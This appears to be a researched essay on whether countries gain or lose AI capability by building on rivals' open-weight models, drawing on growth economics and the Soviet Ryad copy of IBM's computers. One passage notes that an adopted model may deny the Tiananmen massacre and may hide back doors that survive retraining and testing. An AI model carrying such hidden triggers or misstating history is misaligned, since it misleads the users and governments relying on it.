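# Whether building on a rival's released AI models speeds or stunts national AI capability

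## What does a country get when a rival releases a model?

Some AI companies publish their finished models for anyone to download, and governments and firms in other countries build on them instead of starting from scratch. A few years ago, Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta, was a common starting point. By July 2026, Chinese models from the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models dominated downloads worldwide, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their strongest models for download.

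A country that builds on a rival's model can have a capable system within days but may be no closer to making the next one itself. Analysts disagree about how often that happens, and similar disagreements about copying foreign technology predate AI. Soviet planners decided in the 1960s to copy IBM's computers, Japanese firms copied the same machines, and Korean manufacturers began with other companies' designs, with very different results.

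### What it takes to make a model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It contains a neural network, which is a very large number of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, software runs text through the network, measures the errors in its predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. After enough rounds, the weights hold whatever ability the model has in grammar, chemistry or computer code. The network's architecture is its design, meaning what kinds of units it has and how they connect.

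The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, divides the development of an AI model into stages. Workers first collect and clean the data. In pretraining, the costly first stage of training, the model learns from a very large body of text. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a language, a task or a style. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including data, skilled staff and computing power.

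AI companies use much of their compute for work that nobody outside the company sees. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of the models it released took only 9.6% of that. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two much smaller Chinese firms, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong, and their final runs took 22.6% and 12.3%. The people who did the earlier work know things that the finished model does not reveal, such as which mixtures of data failed, or what to do when a run on thousands of chips goes wrong in its third week.

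### What a release contains

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the trained weights as files that anyone with the hardware can run and modify. Users also need the architecture to run the weights, so the developer publishes that too, usually with a technical report and a licence. Some licences have conditions. For example, the Chinese lab Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 on terms that require large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, as the law professor Chinmayi Sharma notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026).

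The developer usually withholds the training data and most details of the training method. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 27 open-weight models against 24 criteria for disclosing how a developer pretrained a model. On average the models met 5.19 of them. None came with its training code or with data that an outsider could reassemble. Most developers (23 of 27) gave the size of the training text, but only five adequately explained how they had acquired it and only two gave its mix of languages, which is probably the first thing a government would want to know before adapting a model to Malay or Swahili. Some developers now disclose less than they used to. DeepSeek's early models met six of the criteria, and its V4-Flash met three. The standard is fairly demanding, so partial information may exist even where a model missed a criterion. But the criteria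 come from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores whole companies on openness about their models and also placed Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta in the bottom half.

Commercial caution explains at least some of this. When OpenAI published open weights in August 2025, former Google DeepMind researcher Aleksa Gordic told Fortune (2025) that companies making such releases try to be useful to the public while revealing as little as possible of what their main business depends on.

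Some releases include more than the model's weights. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also published its training datasets, its training and evaluation code, and major intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Researchers sometimes call this an "open-recipe" release. An outsider can rerun an open recipe with one ingredient changed and see the effect. With only the weights, an outsider can study the finished model but has to guess at most of the choices that led to it.

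The follower also inherits those choices. (A follower here is a country or firm that uses a leader's technology to catch up with the frontier, the most capable technology of the day.) *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building search systems from fully open parts, gives the example of a Chinese model that denies the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Researchers can retrain a model to drop a known behaviour like this, but the model may still have other unwanted behaviours or hidden back doors even if it passes the tests afterwards.

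### Five ways to build on a release

What a country learns from a rival's model depends mostly on how much of the work the country does itself. There are roughly five ways to use a released model, starting with the one that requires the least work.

1. Run the model as it is. In 2025 Malaysia launched a "sovereign AI" service that consisted of DeepSeek running on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, though the government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.
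2. Fine-tune it. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI are both adaptations of Llama.
3. Train another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. MiniMax, according to Anthropic, collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude for this purpose.
4. Copy the architecture and pretrain new weights, as some Chinese labs did with Llama's design.
5. Study the published methods and design something different, as DeepSeek did on the way to R1, the reasoning model that startled investors in January 2025.

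A follower can distill a closed model such as Claude, but open weights make distillation easier. The follower can run the "teacher" model on its own machines, where the developer cannot cut off access.

These five activities exercise four abilities: using a technology, adapting it, producing it and originating it. Running a model takes only the ability to use the technology. Fine-tuning takes the ability to adapt it, which is much easier to acquire than the ability to produce it. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications advisory agency, found that customising released weights typically needs far less technical knowledge, money and compute than training a new model, and expected the difference to keep growing. Many governments have settled for adapting. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* draws on a 2026 index of state-backed AI projects outside the United States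 and China, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed their approach, 19 built on somebody else's open weights, 17 started from scratch and 4 did both.

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher," is harder to classify. The student is usually an existing model, so the work is a form of adapting. A lab that includes a rival's outputs in its own model's pretraining data is instead producing a model, with help from the rival's. Both approaches need an existing teacher, so, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, they cannot directly advance the frontier.

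A follower that pretrains new weights on a borrowed architecture shows that it can produce models. It had to find the data, keep the chips running and track down faults, and it could do the same for the next generation without the original supplier's help. Originating means finding designs and methods that nobody has published yet. In practice, a lab can hardly do that without also being able to produce, since it has to train models to test its ideas.

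Production capability also depends on model size. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small lab's attempt to match Alibaba's small Qwen2-1.5B model for about $5,000, using a type of graphics card sold to gamers. A university team could learn a lot about training models that way, but not how to keep a training run working across tens of thousands of chips. A national laboratory that has trained only small models has production capability only for small models.

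### A test for dependence

A follower's dependence combines how much it would lose if the source stopped supplying models and how long it would take to replace what it lost. A follower that would lose a great deal but could replace it in a month is not very dependent, and neither is one that would need years to replace something it hardly uses.

The test gives its clearest result for companies that rent a closed model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its Claude models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide, who lost access at once (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Hrant Kostanyan has this risk in mind when he argues, in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight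 AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), that open weights turn a rented service into something the user owns. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open models, but he is right on this narrow point. Nobody can recall weights that a user has already downloaded, and they keep working after a ban or the developer's bankruptcy.

The follower can lose access to the next version, and Sharma argues that countries that adopt Chinese models depend on China in this way. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open models have been an average of four months behind the closed frontier since January 2026. If all open releases stopped, a follower that could not improve its model would be four months behind on the first day and sixteen months behind a year later.

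Releases could stop or become less frequent. Meta's AI chief has said that the company's Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has signalled that it may become more closed too, so future open releases are in doubt for two of the model families that state-backed projects have relied on. On October 16, 2026, the Chinese government also proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that they would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology but exempt access through an online connection to a developer's servers. Foreign users would keep online access, which the developer can cut off, but might lose the ability to run the models themselves. Six days later, an account affiliated with Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax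 had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026), which suggests that Beijing wants to control releases rather than end them.

How long a country takes to replace a rival's model depends on whether one developer or all of them stop releasing models. If one stops, a ministry can fine-tune another developer's model, perhaps within a few months. Sharma thinks most adopters could still switch this way and calls their dependence shallow. If every developer stopped, the ministry would have to learn to pretrain its own model, which could take years. A follower that already pretrains would continue, but it would lose a source of ideas and a useful point of comparison.

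A country that can use a rival's model might still depend on others for chips. Brookings (2026), the Washington think tank, recommends that countries map their dependencies separately for each layer of AI, from minerals and energy through computing hardware to data, models and talent. It then recommends diversifying suppliers, because almost no country can be fully self-sufficient.

### Two answers

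People who think imitation speeds a country up usually start with how much compute goes into finding out what works. If about nine tenths of OpenAI's research compute went on something other than final runs, a follower who can see what worked should be able to skip much of that. Denain and Wu infer that, if this is right, firms behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of their compute. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models, one of which has a training cost that is uncertain by a factor of ten. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to settle the question.

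The rest of this case is that engineers who work on a strong model get practice with data, hardware and testing that they could not get from a closed service. They also become better able to understand the next outside advance, a skill economists call absorptive capacity. In an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, supporters of open weights compare them to open software, which they say gave generations of American engineers a common body of knowledge to build on. On this view, a country that starts from scratch spends years rediscovering what it could have learned from released models.

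Sceptics ask what those engineers would otherwise have been doing, since skilled people and money are scarce. A fine-tuned version of a rival's model will nearly always beat a country's first home-made one, so any minister or chief executive who has to show results this year will fund the fine-tuning. But engineers learn pretraining only by doing it. The same choice returns with each new release, when the rival's model is better and the country's engineers have no more pretraining experience than before. Sharma warns that fine-tuned models, software tools and trained engineers could accumulate around Chinese model families faster than adopters can move away, which economists call lock-in. The Centre for Future Generations argues that if Europe adopted Chinese models uncritically, it would replace one dependency with another.

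Almost everyone agrees that a team learns something from fine-tuning, but they disagree about whether it learns what pretraining requires and what a government does with the money it saves. European state-backed projects increasingly trained models from scratch in 2025, including Switzerland's Apertus and Spain's ALIA, whereas earlier projects had often adapted models from the French company Mistral. An optimist could take this as a sign that teams are moving up from fine-tuning to pretraining, but the index counts projects and does not track the people who work on them. If the people who built the new models had never done fine-tuning, the earlier projects may have taught them little and competed with them for staff.

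## When does economic theory expect imitation to pay?

The debate over building on a rival's AI models repeats one that economists have had about late industrialisers since at least the 1950s. Four ideas from that literature often come up in discussions of open models, usually without their original conditions. A growth model from 2006 combines copying and home-grown innovation in a single equation, which can be used to work out when copying stops being worthwhile and what a free release changes.

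### Backwardness as an advantage

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962) argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* that a latecomer's industry can grow faster than the pioneer's did, because the latecomer can take over technology that already works instead of repeating the pioneer's experiments. The further behind it is, the more there is to take. Latecomers usually lacked the private capital and experienced entrepreneurs that England had, but *Alexander Gerschenkron* (Fishlow, 2003) explains that other institutions, chiefly the banks and the state, made up for the shortage. A government that buys chips and hires a team to build a national model from a released one fits this pattern quite well.

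Gerschenkron described countries that did industrialise, so his cases are a poor guide to countries that had the same backlog of technology available but never managed to use it. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) allows for such countries in a modern version of his idea. In this version, if countries below some threshold are bad at absorbing foreign technology, the world splits into two groups, and the lower one may keep falling behind.

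The basic framework of Acemoglu and colleagues has no such threshold. Every country ends up growing at the same rate as the frontier, however badly it is run. A country that grew more slowly would fall so far behind that copying became very easy, and its growth would pick up again. Countries differ in how far behind they settle. A given effort brings in new technology at a rate of θ × q^(−ε), where q is the country's technology as a share of the frontier, θ is its absorptive capacity and ε sets how strongly backwardness helps. With the values they use to draw their diagram, the country settles at about 55% of the frontier, and raising θ by half would take it to about 80%. So a country whose AI improves as fast as America's might still be permanently behind, and its growth rate is weak evidence that imitation is working.

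### Learning from other people's work

The concept of absorptive capacity comes from the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who define it in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject. Firms build this capacity as a by-product of their own research or manufacturing, or by sending staff for technical training.

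Much of the supporting evidence comes from the psychology of learning. Students who already knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. When other students wrote programs by analogy with examples, their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked. An engineer who downloads a model's weights gets an excellent example but very little explanation of why it works.

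The argument implies that a firm may not be able to copy now and learn later. Knowledge accumulates, so a firm that doesn't invest in a field early may later be unable to take in what others discover there. Hiring one or two experts to follow the literature may not solve this, because their colleagues need enough background to understand what the experts report.

Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity is less helpful on what counts as related knowledge, so it can't settle whether fine-tuning prepares people for pretraining.

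The economist Kenneth Arrow gives a partial answer in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). He started from the finding that each doubling of the total number of airframes built cut the labour needed per airframe by about a fifth. He explained this by arguing that people learn by trying to solve problems as they work, so he used a country's accumulated investment to measure its experience. Because other firms pick up some of what one firm learns, firms left to themselves invest too little.

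Arrow also observed that people soon stop learning much from repeating essentially the same problem. A team probably learns a great deal from its first fine-tuned model and very little from its twentieth, unless the task changes. The weakness of Arrow's formal model is that people learn only as a by-product of ordinary production, although he acknowledged that education and research exist to make people learn faster. This omission matters a lot for AI because companies may spend most of their research compute on experiments, judging by Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI. A country could in principle gain pretraining experience by running small experiments, without ever launching a competitive product.

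### Lock-in

Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) is about technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. In one example, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B is worth 4, but B improves three times as fast with adoption and would overtake A after 30 adopters. The first person picks A, which makes it slightly better, so the second person picks it too, and nobody finds out how good B could have become. In a fuller version, two kinds of user with different tastes arrive in random order, and a chance run of one kind can put its favourite so far ahead that everybody chooses it from then on.

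If A is a rival's released model and B is a domestic one, this is the sceptics' case. Each ministry chooses sensibly, but the domestic model never gets the users, tools and practice that would improve it.

In Arthur's model, though, adopters choose once and nobody owns either technology. An owner of B who expected it to win eventually could pay the first 30 adopters to take it, and a government can similarly support early adoption by buying domestic models for its own offices. Users of AI models can also choose again every few months, often by just redoing the fine-tuning. Lock-in seems more plausible for skills. If a country's engineers have all spent five years adapting other people's models, they can't gain the skills to build their own by downloading a better model.

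### Finding the switching point

In *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth*, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Fabrizio Zilibotti (2006) ask when a country should stop relying on imitation. A country far behind the technological frontier can do well by channelling money to its existing firms and managers, who know how to run large projects and can install foreign technology. As it approaches the frontier, it has less left to copy and does better with younger firms and more turnover, because innovation depends more on finding the right people and replacing the wrong ones.

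Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2002), in *Vertical Integration and Distance to Frontier*, give a simple equation for this:

next period's a = (η + γa) / (1 + g)

Here a is the follower's technology as a share of the frontier, so a = 1 means that it has caught up, and g is the frontier's growth rate. The gain from copying, η, doesn't depend on a, so it is proportionally largest for a country with little technology. The gain from building on the country's own technology is γ, which is why it multiplies a. Dividing by 1 + g adjusts for the frontier's growth over the same period.

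The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that the frontier grows by 5% per period, so 1 + g = 1.05. A country that imitates has η = 0.30 and γ = 0.65, and one that innovates has η = 0.14 and γ = 0.91. (Innovators still copy a bit, and imitators still build on what they know.)

A country stops gaining on the frontier when next period's a equals this period's, which happens at a = η / (1 + g − γ). For the imitator this is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. For the innovator it is 0.14 / 0.14 = 1, so the innovator eventually catches up. The two strategies give the same result when 0.30 + 0.65a = 0.14 + 0.91a, or a ≈ 0.62. Below that, imitation is faster. Above it, innovation is. Three countries that start at 0.40 would develop like this:

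| Period | Always imitates | Always innovates | Imitates, then switches at 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The country that does everything itself trails the pure imitator for five periods, so a minister judging by results during that time would cancel the programme. The pure imitator gets stuck at 0.75 of the frontier's level, growing at the same 5% as the frontier. *Innovation Strategy and Economic Development* measures firms' strategies from the text of their financial reports and finds that firms far from the frontier grow faster by adopting existing technology, which fits the general pattern.

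A faster frontier weakens the case for switching, which I think people who worry about imitation tend to overlook. If the frontier grows by 25% per period and everything else stays the same, the imitator settles at 0.50 and the innovator at 0.41. Neither reaches 0.62, so imitation is permanently the better choice. A follower's own research may speed up along with the field, which would raise γ and could restore the original result. But a country that can't speed up its own research would be right to keep copying.

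### What a free release changes

In this model, a release of open weights raises η. What follows depends on whose η it raises.

Suppose the release helps only imitators, raising their η from 0.30 to 0.36. They settle at 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90, much closer to the frontier. But the point at which innovation becomes faster also rises, from 0.62 to about 0.85, because switching now means giving up more. An example would be a release of polished weights with good fine-tuning tools but hardly any information about the training data or failed experiments. Users could improve their products at once, but a team trying to pretrain its own model would be little better off than before.

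A country in this position can look successful for a long time without switching. Starting from 0.40, it reaches 0.87 after six periods, while the country that had no release and switched at the right moment reaches only 0.78 and doesn't overtake it until the twelfth period.

If the release also raises η by 0.06 for innovators, the switching point stays at 0.62, because both sides of the comparison rise by the same amount. The country should still switch at that point, but it gets there sooner. Starting from 0.40 and switching at the right time, it would draw level with the frontier in the sixth period. The formula would then take it past the frontier, to 1.43, but it no longer applies once there is nobody left to copy. An open recipe like that of the Swiss Apertus project comes closest to this case. Ordinary weights can also help a lab that pretrains, for instance by generating training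 text or serving as a comparison for its own model.

A rival could also publish a detailed training recipe without usable weights, which would help only those who pretrain. If innovators' η were 0.20 and imitators' η returned to 0.30, the switching point would fall to about 0.38.

Most releases probably fall somewhere between the imitators-only case and the equal one. Islam and Zaman found that developers disclose little about pretraining, which suggests that releases help imitators more. But a good technical report can help a strong lab a lot even if it leaves out most of what an auditor would want.

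So far, imitation hasn't stunted anyone in the sense the sceptics mean. A country that waits until 0.85 to switch to innovation is making the right choice, given its η and γ, and can switch whenever it likes, because the model holds γ fixed. A country that has never innovated is therefore exactly as good at it as one that has practised for years. If Arrow, Cohen and Levinthal are right, this assumption is wrong. Suppose the long wait leaves the country with a γ of 0.85 for innovation instead of 0.91. Innovation would then never be faster than imitation below the frontier, and a country that switched anyway would slide back to 0.70. At least with these numbers, a small loss of skill can rule out the switch entirely. The two camps seem to me to disagree mainly about how much γ decays, or fails to grow, while a country imitates, and only the historical cases can offer evidence on that.

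### Why countries switch late, or never

A country might not switch from imitation to innovation even if it could still do so profitably. Acemoglu and colleagues think that governments can switch too soon or too late. Some backward countries switch too soon, so investment subsidies and limits on competition may help them for a while. But the firms that benefit from those policies have an incentive to keep them in place. In a 2002 working paper with the same title, Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti let these firms bribe politicians to keep the policies, which makes it more likely that the country never catches up. In AI, the incumbents might be the companies with contracts to host and adapt foreign models for the government. They could defend their position without bribes or bad faith, because they could truthfully say that their product is better than the domestic one.

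Owners may also put off switching from imitation to innovation for longer than is good for the country. In the vertical-integration paper, an owner who keeps everything in-house has no time left to innovate. Handing production to a supplier would free up time and make the economy grow faster, but the owner would have to share the profits. Owners therefore delay, and they delay longer where competition is weak. The more there is to gain from copying, the larger the profits they would have to share. If fixed costs are ignored, the point at which owners choose to switch rises in proportion to η. So a release that helps everyone equally could lead firms to switch later, even though it doesn't change the best switching point.

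Sunk investment works in a similar way. Money a firm has already spent adapting a model family shouldn't affect its next decision, but the fine-tuned versions, test suites and trained staff it paid for would lose much of their value if it switched to another. Customers also want products that work with what they already have. Soviet planners chose IBM's design partly to get IBM's software, and a hospital that has tuned its records system to one model will ask a domestic supplier for something that behaves the same way. Copying the leader's behaviour closely enough to satisfy that hospital can take up most of a small lab's time.

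The right time to switch from imitation to innovation is also very hard to identify. Korea's records of technology contracts are about as good as such data get, and the estimates still vary. Choi and Shim (2024), in *From Adoption to Innovation*, calculated that Korea should have moved its subsidies from adopting foreign technology to domestic innovation in 2003. Shim (2025), in *From Imitator to Innovator*, put the best date at 1985, when Korea's GDP was 55% of Japan's. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the earlier paper held the budget fixed and revised the split every ten years. But Shim also attributed 73% of Korea's productivity growth in 1973 to adoption, while the latest version of *From Adoption to Innovation* (Choi and Shim, 2026) puts the share at 31%. A ministry making this decision about AI now will mostly be guessing, since economists still disagree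 about Korea's best date decades later.

### What the model leaves out

In the equation, the gain from copying never stops, but a real supplier can stop releasing models. An imitator that had reached 0.90 thanks to free releases would drop to about 0.84 one period after they ended, on its way back to 0.75. If it could no longer copy at all, it would have only its γ of 0.65 to rely on, compared with 0.91 for the innovator. Imitation is therefore a worse choice than the resting points suggest, and how much worse depends on how likely a cut-off is.

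Cut-offs might also push followers to innovate. Blanding and Wen (2026), in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, warn that restricting critical technologies can spur the breakthroughs that the restrictions aim to prevent. Other followers change suppliers. In June 2026, an American order, which the Commerce Department later reversed, made Anthropic switch off two of its models. Within days, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the legal and security site Lawfare. In the terms used here, this protected Rio's η but did not raise its γ.

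Followers in the economic model copy from the true frontier, but the strongest AI models are closed, so open-weight followers copy from something slightly behind it. If the best available model is at 90% of the frontier, the imitator settles at about 0.68 of the frontier instead of 0.75, and switching to innovation becomes worthwhile from about 0.55. Secrecy should therefore make followers start innovating earlier, and it may increase as they catch up. Choi and Shim found that foreign firms charged Korean buyers more for technology when the gap between them was small, which they attributed to the sellers' fear of creating competitors. A developer of open weights charges nothing but has the same fear, and can act on it by keeping its next model closed. Choi and Shim also simulated a complete foreign ban on technology transfers to Korea. Korea's welfare fell by 6.7% and the foreign country's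 rose by 4.6%, although the foreign country lost in the long run because its export market shrank and it had less to learn from Korea.

Finally, the equation measures technology in general, but a country's armed forces may care about only a small part of it. They might prefer a domestic model at 0.60 to a rival's at 0.75, because they know how their own people trained it and can make another during a war. An economics ministry and a defence ministry could accept the same values of η and γ and still disagree about when to switch, because the defence ministry might be willing to pay for pretraining even when it slows the country's overall technological progress.

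## What happened when the Soviet Union copied IBM's computers?

Soviet engineers built some of Europe's best computers in the 1950s, the government decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's instead, and by the 1980s the country was more than a decade behind. People who warn against imitation often cite this history. But Soviet computing had serious problems before anyone copied IBM, and most of what went wrong afterwards would probably have hurt a home-grown design too.

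### Good computers, few programs

According to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979), the Soviet Union was the first country in continental Europe to build a stored-program computer, in 1951, and the third in the world to put a computer into serial production. Sergei Lebedev designed that first machine in Kiev and later led a Moscow institute, where he developed his best-known computer, the BESM-6. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as any other in Soviet serial production, though it fell well short of the CDC 6600, an American machine of 1963–64. Slow memory and unreliable tape drives and printers also held it back. Soviet factories built a little over 150 BESM-6s between 1965 and 1977.

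Lebedev's customers mostly needed long scientific calculations. American businesses had meanwhile found computers useful for payrolls, stock records and billing. Soviet planners wanted similar systems to help run the economy, but had almost nothing suitable. Soviet computers came in many designs that couldn't exchange programs. The BESM-6 handled data in units of six bits (binary digits), and the Minsk-32, a common machine for office work, in units of seven. Owners also repaired and altered their own machines, so two offices with the same model often couldn't share a program either. In September 1969 the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn told officials that the country's stock of software was roughly where America's had been in 1960. V. V. Przhiyalkovsky, who later ran the copying programme, recalls the remark in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*.

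IBM had already dealt with incompatibility for its own customers. In 1964 it announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that ran the same programs. A customer could start with a cheap model and later move to a bigger one without rewriting anything, because every model used the same basic instructions and stored data in the same eight-bit units. IBM called the rules that programs rely on the machine's architecture, which is a different use of the word from the architecture of a neural network. IBM spent about $5 billion on the family and had built more than 35,000 machines by 1970.

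IBM published the architecture of its computers because customers' programmers needed to know it, and patents didn't cover it. Anyone who built different circuits that implemented the same architecture could in principle run the software that IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars writing. IBM also treated much of that software as public. A Soviet engineer could therefore get a working product and a description of its behaviour, but very little information about how to manufacture the machine. Someone who downloads an open-weight model today is in much the same position.

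### How Moscow chose IBM's design

The decision to copy IBM took almost four years. In 1966 the state economic plan required the Ministry of the Radio Industry to design a computer family called Ryad ("row" or "series"), with compatible software and speeds from 10,000 to 1 million operations a second. The ministry first gave the work to Lebedev's institute. V. K. Levin, who led the project after that, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that the institute wrote about fifty pages and doubted the idea of a compatible family. Its engineers were busy with their own machines, and so were most of the other leading teams.

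On 27 January 1967 a commission under Dorodnitsyn recommended that the new Ryad machines follow System/360's architecture so that they could run IBM's programs. Przhiyalkovsky writes that nobody proposed an alternative. One technical argument came from a study by the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Applied Mathematics, which found that programs for IBM's design took up a third to two-thirds as much memory as similar programs for the BESM-6.

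The ministry then gave Levin's design bureau six months to draw up a plan. Mikhail Sulim, the official in charge of computers, hoped for a partnership with French companies, but they never made a workable offer. Levin's team delivered plans for four compatible models that summer. On 30 December 1967 the government approved the programme and divided the design work between Minsk, Yerevan and a new institute in Moscow. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined over the next year or so. Some joined reluctantly because they already had their own computer projects. East Germany was already copying System/360.

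In August 1969 Bashir Rameev, the deputy chief designer responsible for software, reopened the question by proposing a switch to the System 4, made by the British company ICL, or the closely related Siemens 4004 from West Germany. Both companies held licences from RCA, an American firm that had followed System/360's design, so their machines were similar to IBM's. ICL wanted allies against IBM, so it offered full documentation, technical support and joint work on the next generation of computers. American export controls ruled out any such arrangement with IBM.

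*Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010) reproduces Rameev's notes from the decisive meeting on 18 December 1969. Sulim, by then a deputy minister, said that mastering IBM's operating system (the software that manages a computer's memory, storage and programs) would take 2,200 person-years, or about three years for 700 people. Dorodnitsyn, whose commission had recommended IBM's design in 1967, now thought it would take at least four years and preferred ICL. Lebedev also preferred ICL, arguing that Soviet programmers would learn more from developing a system together with the British.

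The designers who had already started work opposed switching to the British company ICL. Przhiyalkovsky, then head of the Minsk team, said that 7,000 units already had design documents and that switching would delay work by at least a year. The chief designer, S. A. Krutovskikh, expected a delay of up to two years and said that the country couldn't buy 150 British machines. Mikhail Shura-Bura, a leading software specialist, thought that IBM's software was better. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, warned that without licences and its own designs the country would only repeat what others had done, but he wanted to postpone any work with ICL until the next generation. The minister, V. D. Kalmykov, ended the discussion by ruling out ICL and proposing to ask the East Germans for more help.

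Sulim and Rameev left the programme. Lebedev tried to warn the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, in person that copying IBM would destroy the Soviet computer industry, but he only got to see a deputy.

These notes come from the losing side, and Levin maintains that the quarrels were personal and barely affected the project. The notes still suggest that the final argument was mostly about which company to copy and whether to have its help. IBM's design had practical advantages, since Soviet bookshops sold translations of its manuals, ICL's help would have cost scarce foreign currency, and two years of design work already depended on IBM's architecture. Lebedev's own plan was more ambitious. He wanted a family of small and medium computers, a separate supercomputer, and a joint effort with West European firms to reach the fourth generation before the Americans.

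### What the programme produced

Soviet planners meant to have Ryad in series production by 1970, but the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) put the programme at least three years behind schedule. Soviet factories built about 1,300 digital computers of all kinds in 1972, against about 3,000 in Japan and more than 20,000 in the United States. Official statements implied that Moscow hoped to build 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975, while the CIA expected a few hundred.

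The main shortage was parts. To make 3,000 of the simpler Ryads in a year, factories would have needed 50 to 60 million integrated circuits, chips that each combine many electronic components. The whole country made 30 to 40 million in 1972, and military equipment needed some of them. The factories would also have needed about 10,000 magnetic disc units, and Soviet plants made hardly any.

The new machines were expensive as well. A Minsk-32 cost 320,000 roubles. The ES-1020, a small Ryad with about the same computing power, was expected to cost about 600,000, and the next model up, the ES-1030, about 900,000. IBM charged about $250,000 for a machine comparable to the ES-1030, roughly a fifth as much at the official exchange rate. Many customers had little reason to want a Ryad, and the Minsk factory planned to triple its output of the old Minsk-32, to 900 a year.

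Copying didn't save much money either. In 1967 Dorodnitsyn estimated that developing Ryad's hardware and software would cost 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, more than twice what IBM had spent on the original. Official exchange rates are a poor guide to real costs, but the programme also used a lot of labour. Soviet sources counted 300,000 people working on it across the USSR and Eastern Europe, when the entire American computer industry employed about 172,000.

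Production grew, and by 1979, according to Goodman, several thousand Ryads were in operation. A second series, Ryad-2, was modeled on IBM's System/370, the successor to System/360. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1980) estimated that Soviet and East European general-purpose computers had been about seven years behind the West's in the mid-1970s. It forecast that the lag would grow, and that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

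That forecast can be tested. Malinovsky reports a 1991 study in which Rameev counted 13,613 general-purpose computers in use in the Soviet Union on 1 January 1989. A little over 10,000 of them belonged to the main Ryad models. Some machines had presumably gone out of use by then, so total production was higher, but officials had once told an American consulting firm that the country would have 35,000 Ryads by 1980. Rameev matched each model with the IBM machine closest to it in speed. These are seven of the ten main entries:

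| Soviet-bloc model | First built | IBM counterpart | Counterpart first built | Gap in years | In use, January 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1022 | 1974 | 360/50 | 1965 | 9 | 3,396 |
| ES-1033 | 1975 | 370/145 | 1971 | 4 | 1,405 |
| ES-1035 | 1977 | 370/138 | 1976 | 1 | 1,872 |
| ES-1045 | 1979 | 3031 | 1978 | 1 | 1,069 |
| ES-1061 | 1980 | 370/158 | 1973 | 7 | 400 |
| ES-1036 | 1983 | 370/148 | 1977 | 6 | 933 |
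| ES-1066 and ES-1086 | 1984 | 3033 | 1980 | 4 | 43 |

Half of all the computers in Rameev's count were at the level of Western models from 1971 or earlier, a lag of at least 17 years. So the CIA was about right about the computers people would be using. The lag in new models is less clear, but it didn't grow steadily. It was four to nine years for the models of 1974 and 1975 and four to seven years for those of the 1980s. Users fell further behind largely because they kept old models for so long. The most common computer in the country in 1989 was the ES-1022, a 1974 design at the level of Western models from 1965.

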